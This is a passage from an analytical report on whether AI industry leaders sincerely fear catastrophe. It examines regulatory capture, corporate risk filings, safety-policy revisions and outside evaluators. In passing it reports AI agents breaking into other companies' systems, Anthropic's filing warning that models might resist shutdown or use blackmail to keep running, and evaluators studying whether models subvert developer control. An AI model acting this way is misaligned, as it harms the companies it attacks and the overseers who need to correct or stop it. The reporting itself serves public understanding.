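### Rules that cost rivals more

The charge of regulatory capture has better support. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its form, and that "they can prevent competition" by doing so.

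Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) says that Anthropic accepts evaluators inside its offices and asks governments to require the same of its competitors. Accepting evaluators puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if no other company does, but it may become an advantage if every company has to. The economist Bruce Yandle used the name "Bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions in which some members support a rule on principle and others because they profit from it. The name comes from the American laws that closed bars on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because their competitors had to shut. In Il Foglio's view, Anthropic has both motives.

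The burden can be very unequal. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A challenger with revenue of $2 billion would have to spend 10 per cent of it on the same service.

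Amodei answers that the rules should spare such companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller firms that don't work at the frontier. This would protect most start-ups and is real evidence against the charge, but it wouldn't protect the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear, a company about to reach the frontier.

The American Conservative also objects to METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A competitor could reasonably ask for a different evaluator because of this link, though it doesn't prove that METR would be lenient with Anthropic.

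A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also ask for rules that bind its rivals. If Amodei believes that a frontier model can escape and do great damage, he has to worry about his rivals' models as well as his own, and rules that bound only Anthropic wouldn't protect against theirs. It is therefore hard to tell from his request whether he is motivated by self-interest or by sincere concern about the risk.

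#### Does capture fit a pause?

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that regulatory capture doesn't explain a call for a pause. Companies normally want a friendly regulator to keep competitors out so that they can sell more or charge higher prices. Taxi owners may lobby for a limit on licences, for example, but they don't ask the city to take all taxis, including their own, off the road.

This is persuasive about a full stop, which would have halted the leaders' own next models, but less so about pacing. Cartels make money by agreeing to produce less, and the labs spend enormous sums on training new models largely because their rivals do. If they all slowed down together, each could keep selling its current models and save some of that money. Anthropic would save less than it seems, because it has already committed to so much computing power, but a joint slowdown could still be quite comfortable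 for the leading companies.

That makes the request for an antitrust waiver look worse. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the waiver "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies wondered whether it would strengthen the largest firms.

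But the legal problem is real, and people with no shares to sell had raised it earlier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when it is clearly beneficial. In June 2026, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Then, about a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

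So Amodei had an honest reason to ask for a waiver, but it could still do harm, depending largely on its scope. Companies would find it hard to abuse a waiver that let them discuss only safety tests and limits on training, with a government lawyer in the room. If they could also discuss prices, release dates or which customers to serve, Hanley and Rao would be right. The scope the labs accept would help show whether they want a cartel.

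### What Nvidia has to protect

CBS News asked Huang why Americans should trust him on AI safety, given what his company sells. He answered that Nvidia's success "is directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services", and that its value would fall if the industry didn't keep deploying them safely.

He is right about ordinary failures. If AI agents broke into somebody's computers every week, customers would stop buying them, and the labs would need fewer chips. His argument is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose going at full speed adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves Nvidia worthless. Nvidia was worth $5.3 trillion in September, so this risk would cost shareholders about $53 billion on average. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on 14 September amid talk of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone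 while downplaying AI risks*. That fall cost shareholders roughly $180 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would therefore prefer the risk to a slowdown, even though the catastrophe would also harm everyone else, who would get none of the profits.

Anthropic's value depends on safe products at least as much as Nvidia's does, so Amodei could give Huang's answer word for word. Yet he draws the opposite conclusion about the danger.

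Pacing might not hurt Nvidia much. According to udn, Bloomberg's analysts expected slower frontier AI development to have a limited effect on revenue from AI chips in 2026 and 2027, because stricter testing, extra training for safety and constant monitoring all need computing power. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that "there's not going to be a material slowdown". If they are right, Huang has less reason to fear Amodei's plan than the fall in Nvidia's share price suggests.

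Huang has a clearer interest in China. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but the government still bars it from selling its most advanced chips there. The argument for those restrictions is that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands. If Huang admitted even a small chance of catastrophe, he would help the people who want to stop the sales. This may explain why he wouldn't name a single downside of selling to China when Dwarkesh Patel pressed him. The subject has since become more sensitive because congressional committees are investigating the suspected diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China, although the attorney general has said the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

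Business and political interests do not easily explain some of Huang's statements. He was already dismissing the danger in 2023, when almost nobody with power was proposing a slowdown. "It's no different than how microwaves work," he told a New Yorker writer who had admitted to some dread about AI. In September 2026 he also praised Jacob Coxon's courage in resigning from Anthropic, although this did nothing to help his company's sales.

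Executives' opinions may also shape their business interests. Someone who thinks AI is like a microwave will happily build a company that sells it to everyone, while someone who fears it may found a company devoted to safety. The table would then show the same match between interests and opinions even if every executive had been sincere.

By November the companies' financial interests had begun to overlap. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, so Huang's company now profits if Anthropic does well. Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Andy Jassy therefore has a larger financial interest in the success of Amodei, whose warnings are the best known, than most people who share Amodei's fears.

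### The president on the telephone

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump rang him, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax," Trump said, and he promised that the robots would not take over (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). Trump suggested that the people calling for a slowdown were playing into the hands of political opponents and China. He also told Huang, "I'm with you all the way" (International Business Times, *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*). Huang replied that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue.

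Even that day Trump said that "we have to do things and do them prudently", as long as this didn't stop the industry. His administration softened further during the autumn, when it set up the hotline with China for AI incidents and endorsed something like embedded evaluation. It probably wouldn't have set up the hotline if it considered the risk a hoax.

An executive who contradicts President Trump takes a commercial risk. On 14 September, Trump attacked Amodei by name, writing that his administration had already stopped him from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has also been in conflict with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO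 that could break records* (2026). Both companies had learned that the government could stop them from selling, though none of this shows that it punished either of them for its warnings.

That means their warnings carried more risk than they appear to. Altman repeated his after Trump's attack, when he could have kept quiet. The risk shrank in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigns in which anger about data centres played a large part. By the time Amodei proposed his five principles on 30 November, the people who would write the law wanted to hear from him. His September essay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its November sequel, unless he already expected the Democrats to win when he wrote it.

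Executives can gain a lot by agreeing with Trump. Huang resigned on 12 November after a personal scandal that raised questions about national security, and five days later Nvidia's board indicated that it didn't intend to take him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the board to reinstate him, which it did on 23 November. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying that the directors "decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia's shares rose 31 per cent that day.

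Huang held his views on AI long before he needed this favour, so it can't explain them. But it does affect how much weight to give his future answers, since he would now find it awkward to say publicly that the president is wrong about AI. Trump has his own interests too. He owns Nvidia shares, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, and said that the previous week's fall in the stock market had "probably" affected his thinking about Huang.

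Executives also can't please the administration just by repeating Trump's words. Ferguson's *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI* describes a deep split between a faction around David Sacks, which wants minimal regulation and minimal export controls, and another, increasingly associated with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which warns about rogue AI. A cautious executive might reasonably say nothing until one faction wins.

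### How far an answer should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much interests matter. Suppose a listener starts with even odds on whether an executive is privately worried about catastrophe. Let *a* be the probability that the executive would give a certain answer if he believed it, and *b* the probability that he would give it if he didn't. After hearing the answer, the listener should put the chance that the executive believes it at *a* / (*a* + *b*).

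Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip seller would reassure the public with probability 0.98 if he wasn't worried and 0.90 if he was, because reassurance suits him either way. When he reassures the public, the chance that he isn't worried rises from 50 per cent to 0.98 / 1.88, or about 52 per cent. Suppose also that the head of a lab would warn the public with probability 0.8 if he was worried and 0.3 if he wasn't. When he warns the public, the chance that he is worried rises from 50 per cent to 0.8 / 1.1, or about 73 per cent.

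On these assumptions the warning is much better evidence of what the speaker thinks. But the assumptions do all the work, and somebody who believes the hype charge would choose others:

| Speaker | Says it if he believes it | Says it if he doesn't | Chance that he believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who reassures whatever he thinks | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Lab head who usually warns only if worried | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73% |
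| Fairly candid seller | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Lab head who profits from warning | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% |

In the last two rows, reassurance serves the executive's interests better than warning does. Disputes over whether to trust Huang or Amodei are mostly about the third column, where the evidence is thin. The falling share prices and the president's anger suggest that warning was against a lab head's interests in September, which is a reason to think that one who wasn't worried would have kept quiet. Huang's long consistency is a reason to think him more candid than the first row assumes, though a commercial motive could also explain it.

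An unexpected answer would be the most informative. If the seller in the first row always either warns or reassures, he warns with probability 0.10 when he is worried and 0.02 when he is not. A single warning from him would raise the chance that he is worried to 83 per cent.

All of these figures concern what the executive believes. His answer is much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. Suppose the listener also starts with even odds that the danger is large, and thinks an executive would be worried with probability 0.6 if it is large and 0.4 if it is small. The lab head who usually warns only if worried would then warn with probability 0.60 if the danger is large and 0.50 if it is small. His warning would raise the listener's probability that the danger is large from 50 per cent to about 55. Reassurance from the seller who reassures whatever he thinks would raise the probability that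 the danger is small from 50 per cent to 50.4.

A selfish motive is a reason to discount someone's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, disagrees about the forecasts with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who don't sell chips. Their disagreement doesn't depend on what the executives in the table say.

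## What companies write when no interviewer is asking

Executives rarely have to defend in court what they tell a podcast about AI safety. Annual reports and share prospectuses carry more legal risk because investors and regulators rely on them. Every public company in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, that lists the most significant risks to its business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company whose list is false or incomplete can face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shareholder lawsuits and criminal charges. The SEC has already fined companies for misleading statements about their AI, and shareholders have sued others for saying too little about AI's risks.

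These penalties make it safer to list a risk than to leave it out, so companies may list even risks they think are unlikely. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* notes that companies don't necessarily expect the outcomes they list. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company is worried. Omissions and specific details are more informative. Even an omission can be innocent, though, because the law concerns harm to the company and its investors, and some of the worst harms from AI would fall mainly on other people.

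### Annual filings and the fear of falling behind

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these annual filings, from over 7,000 companies, for 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 to 43 per cent. Many of them don't seem to be AI companies, since 26 per cent of all companies in 2024 mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

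The researchers then read 444 sentences from the filings of 50 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, 8 on competition and 5 on harm to society. No company in the sample mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risks of many AI agents interacting. Much of the wording was general enough to suit almost any business. Meta, for example, told investors there could be "no assurance" that AI would improve its products. The largest technology companies also tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of AI, and rarely to their own part in building it.

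The sample is only fifty companies. In their sentences about competition, companies warned investors that they might fall behind in AI, adopt it too slowly or lose customers to faster rivals. Moving too slowly is a real danger to shareholders, and employees of the frontier companies described the same pressure in their July letter.

### Two hundred companies and 24 risks

In October 2026, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a broader study, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. To estimate results for the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each of the top 100 once and each of the smaller companies nine times.

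The researchers collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including annual reports, sustainability reports, AI principles and company policies. They left out transcripts of interviews and speeches unless a company had published them as its official position, so the study has almost no overlap with executives' spoken answers. In June they emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

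The researchers searched for 165 terms and collected 7,085 extracts. They then used a language model to check whether companies acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier frameworks, in each extract. The test was lenient because a company only had to recognise publicly that a risk existed or was relevant, and didn't have to describe any response.

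The researchers checked the model against human coders on a random sample of 500 passages. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all, pairs of people scored between 0.43 and 0.72, and the model paired with a person scored between 0.64 and 0.88. The model did well, but people often disagreed about what counts as an acknowledgement. A human reviewer made the final decision for every company and every risk.

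Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70. Given the weights, that means about 65 of the 100 smaller companies acknowledged none.

The table shows how often the 100 largest companies acknowledged some of the risks. Its last column comes from a companion survey of experts by the same group.

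| Risk | Share of the largest 100 that acknowledged it | Among the experts' five most severe? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | No |
| False information | 16% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | Yes |
| Misalignment | 2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | Yes |

Thirteen of the 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The law probably explains part of the gap. A bank that buys a biased model can be sued under existing rules, whereas misalignment had cost few companies any money by the start of 2026.

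The study's design may also explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, which describe individual models and often how developers tested them. A developer that discusses misalignment only in its model cards would therefore be counted as not discussing it. Excluding model cards is fair in a study of company policy, but it probably makes developers look less forthcoming than they are.

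### Things executives had already said aloud

"Competitive dynamics" in the study means that developers or states race one another and so release unsafe systems. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, and only one of the smaller companies did. Yet Sundar Pichai had described that pressure in 2023, when he explained why he couldn't simply tell Google's engineers to stop. Mark Zuckerberg had told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy actor with very strong AI. Alphabet and Meta are in the sample, and neither acknowledged racing or the concentration of power as a risk of AI.

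Executives were more candid about these subjects in interviews than their companies were in official documents. If a company wrote in an official document that racing to build AI was dangerous, shareholders and regulators would ask why it was racing, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read the sentence to a jury. A chief executive who makes the same point on a podcast can present it as a problem for the whole industry.

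### Chip suppliers and cloud companies

The researchers grouped chip suppliers with cloud companies and makers of chipmaking machines as infrastructure providers. The 25 infrastructure providers among the largest 100 acknowledged an average of 4.7 risks. General-purpose developers averaged 8.1, and companies that only use AI in their products or operations averaged 3.0. These groups overlap because a company can belong to several categories.

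Discrimination was the risk acknowledged most often in every group except infrastructure providers, where 13 of the 25 companies (52 per cent) acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks and 12 acknowledged discrimination. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers everything from computer viruses to biological weapons, and it includes companies that fear hackers will use AI to break into their own networks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that kind of warning at Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, which expected attackers to use AI to become more sophisticated. The 52 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many suppliers were thinking about what their own products make possible, such as the danger Patel pressed Jensen Huang about, that a customer could use the chips to attack somebody.

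Among the largest 100 companies, only those in the information sector acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues classify Nvidia as a manufacturer, which means they found no acknowledgement in its documents, even though they count it among the 13 general-purpose developers because it also trains models. The same is true of Amazon and Apple, which they also place outside the information sector. Huang named alignment as one of two faults behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, but months after the researchers collected the documents. Nvidia's next annual report will be a better test of whether he has changed what the company puts in writing.

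### Comparing the documents with experts' fears

The companion survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 participants judged how likely each of 24 risks was to cause severe harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments added no new protections against AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

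Those probabilities are guesses, like Geoffrey Hinton's, and a very bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. But the survey is useful for ranking the risks, which is easier for the experts than putting a number on each one.

Saeri and colleagues compared the experts' ranking with how often the largest 100 companies acknowledged each risk. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to 0.28, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. They compared only 23 risks, because they dropped the welfare of AI systems for lack of good data, so a weak relationship in either direction remains possible, but the interval rules out a close match.

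Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the experts' five-point vulnerability scale went with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk. Even so, where the experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable, companies failed to acknowledge the risk 77 per cent of the time. The experts' view of who was responsible for dealing with a risk had no apparent connection with who acknowledged it.

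One would expect that pattern if companies write mainly about what could hurt them, even if none of them thought about misalignment and decided to hide it.

### How much silence proves

A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers or competitors. It can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. Seventy-one of the largest 100 companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk. Companies rarely said which risk a measure was meant to reduce, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the risks or the measures.

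The study also left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, the companies that matter most to the debate about catastrophe, because they weren't listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew their sample in December 2025. Most of the documents predate the summer of 2026, when the frontier companies disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies.

Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a few common risks and add others according to their sector and their role in AI. They point to Britain, where listed companies that had to report their greenhouse gas emissions then cut them by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies. The precedent is encouraging, but emissions can be measured in tonnes, and misalignment has no comparable unit. A company that had to report on misalignment could comply with a paragraph written by its lawyers, like those many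 companies already include in their 10-Ks.

### Companies that talk more than their leaders, and less

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how several of the missing companies and their leaders communicate extreme risks. It judged that Anthropic and its leaders did so regularly and without prompting, OpenAI and its leaders sometimes, and Meta and its leaders rarely.

At other companies, the leaders talked about extreme risks more than the companies wrote about them. Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mentioned these risks, although Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg often raised them in interviews. "Rarely" may be a little harsh, since DeepMind had twice updated its published safety framework that year to cover more of them. The contrast was greatest at xAI, which published nothing about extreme risks, although Elon Musk had told senators in 2023 that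 there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everybody.

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". That November, OpenAI published a statement that treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. Someone who followed only Altman's writing would have thought OpenAI was less concerned about these risks than it was.

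The Institute campaigns on these risks and supports its judgements with selected quotations instead of a count, so those judgements deserve less weight than the MIT figures. They are still useful because they separate what a company writes from what its leader says. Musk's warnings, for example, were a poor guide to what xAI would put in writing.

### What SpaceX told investors

Musk's companies had to put more in writing in 2026, because a company selling shares for the first time has to set out its risks much as it would in an annual report. xAI became part of SpaceX in February, and SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, became public on 20 May.

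Musk told a jury that AI "could also kill us all" only weeks before SpaceX filed its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus. The filing's passage on AI regulation has a very different tone. It includes "AI deception" in a long list of problems, between sycophancy and consumer protection. SpaceX presents the list as a source of legal exposure and warns that new rules could raise its costs or force it to restrict some features.

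SpaceX's prospectus gives more detail about the company's chatbot, Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode for making images and an "Unhinged" mode for speech. SpaceX wrote that these modes carry a higher risk of explicit content, misinformation and damage to its reputation. Reuters reports that the company also disclosed allegations that people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children, and warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations, as had already happened. Musk had said in public that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. SpaceX had little choice but to disclose the allegations in its prospectus, because regulators in several countries were investigating them.

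The prospectus was more cautious than Musk on other subjects too. In January he called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer". Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* reported that the company told investors the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable. A prospectus can therefore differ from a chief executive's statements on subjects other than catastrophe, because lawyers tone down promises as well as warnings.

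### Anthropic's 93 pages

In September, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would word the risk that the company might end civilisation. OpenAI's lawyers faced the same problem. Anthropic answered on 26 October in a 335-page filing. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing.

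The length proves little, since companies going public usually list many risks, and Anthropic's include losing key staff and running short of computing power. Anthropic also wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies developed or operated it without enough safeguards. Although Anthropic's own chief executive could have given this warning, the company attributed it to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

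Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the same distance in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he complains that existential risk appears only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. His criticism of the tone is fair, but Anthropic was much more specific about how things could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running. Anthropic also wrote that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Few of the companies in the MIT study acknowledged risks like these.

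These details match what Amodei says in public, but the match is weaker on what Anthropic should do about them. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei has publicly warned every AI company against full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry.

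The two positions can be reconciled, because Amodei was objecting to a process with no human involvement and Anthropic may intend to keep people in charge. But an investor would conclude that Anthropic has to automate much of its research to survive, while Amodei's readers would conclude that automating all of it would be reckless. If both are true, Anthropic has a commercial reason to move towards what its chief executive fears, which supports a law binding every company more than it supports trusting any one of them.

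Anthropic also admitted that a catastrophic accident might cause more damage than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. That supports the objection to Huang's case for relying on liability law, which is that such law works badly when the damage is more than a company can pay.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly. A lawyer would insist on that caveat whatever the company believed. It is still useful to read alongside Amodei's statement that the right choices can make the risks "very small", because people at Anthropic first have to recognise the right choices.

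The company also listed its leaders' public remarks among its risks. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic thought its positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government purchasing and in visa decisions for its employees. Investors could have sued if Anthropic had left this out and the government had then retaliated, so the lawyers had reason to include it even if they thought retaliation unlikely. But influential politicians and regulators had already criticized the company, which makes this more than a routine precaution. Their criticism is also some evidence that Amodei's warnings harmed Anthropic.

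## Do companies act as their leaders speak?

Anthropic told investors that caution could reduce its revenue, but a company can write that without changing what it does. Conduct is usually better evidence than interviews or filings. Readers can judge an action by asking what the company gave up, whether outsiders can check that it happened, and whether the company could reverse it without anyone noticing.

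Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview does fairly well on all three. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Outsiders can't check the February date, but from April they knew the model existed and that they couldn't buy it. Anthropic also couldn't have ended the hold quietly, because a release is public. The precaution was imperfect, since an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

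### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic has a worse record of keeping written promises. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

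Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic would no longer promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when development outran its safety measures. The policy instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with outside review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Dawn, Anthropic would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it.

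Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks it had hoped for, and that governments now put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

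Semafor quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison supports the opposite view, because Ulysses told his sailors to tie him up knowing he would want to be free once he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason. A company makes it in calm conditions, and it matters when a dangerous model is nearly ready and a rival is close behind.

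Anthropic at least made this change openly and explained it, but it was quieter about an earlier one. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude 4 Opus under the third level without fully defining the fourth. The policy's main version history didn't mention the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

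Anthropic revised the policy three more times between February and the end of May 2026, and published marked-up copies each time. Readers can see what the company changed, but nobody outside it can stop a change.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports both pauses in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* and notes that the companies were preparing to sell shares at the time.

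Both companies gave up weeks of training when a rival may have been only a few months behind, and no law required them to stop. But both had just had accidents, and continuing before they had fixed the cause would have been hard to defend. The pauses are therefore better evidence that the companies respond to incidents than that their leaders fear extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

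OpenAI kept some restraints for longer. In mid-September its largest planned training run was still on hold while it added new guardrails, according to The Indian Express. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI gave up more by doing this than by pausing after an accident, because it had intended to sell the model. Outsiders could also see that the model wasn't released.

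GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers didn't wait long. OpenAI's standards worked if it had fixed the faults in the earlier model, but not if it had relaxed the tests. An outsider would need access to the company's internal results to tell which happened.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

Amodei and Altman both promised that kind of access on 12 September, with Altman writing that OpenAI would also have independent evaluators "with employee-like access". Their companies then acted quite differently from each other.

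| | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specific questions about alignment and monitoring |
| Staff and length | Six people, ongoing | For example, six people from Apollo Research for four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Mostly limited to people OpenAI has approved |
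| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

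Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval first. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic then became more open in the talks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish their conclusions.

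For METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded in November that its AI capabilities, as measured on well-specified tests, were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

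The report would worry people who fear recursive self-improvement, but it may have pleased investors two weeks before a record share sale, so it doesn't test whether Anthropic would tolerate a finding that hurt it. Anthropic also offered a job to one of METR's co-authors during the project, who declined. Karpf had predicted that evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the company, but in this case Anthropic approached the evaluator. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.

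OpenAI chose four evaluators and gave each a narrow task. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.

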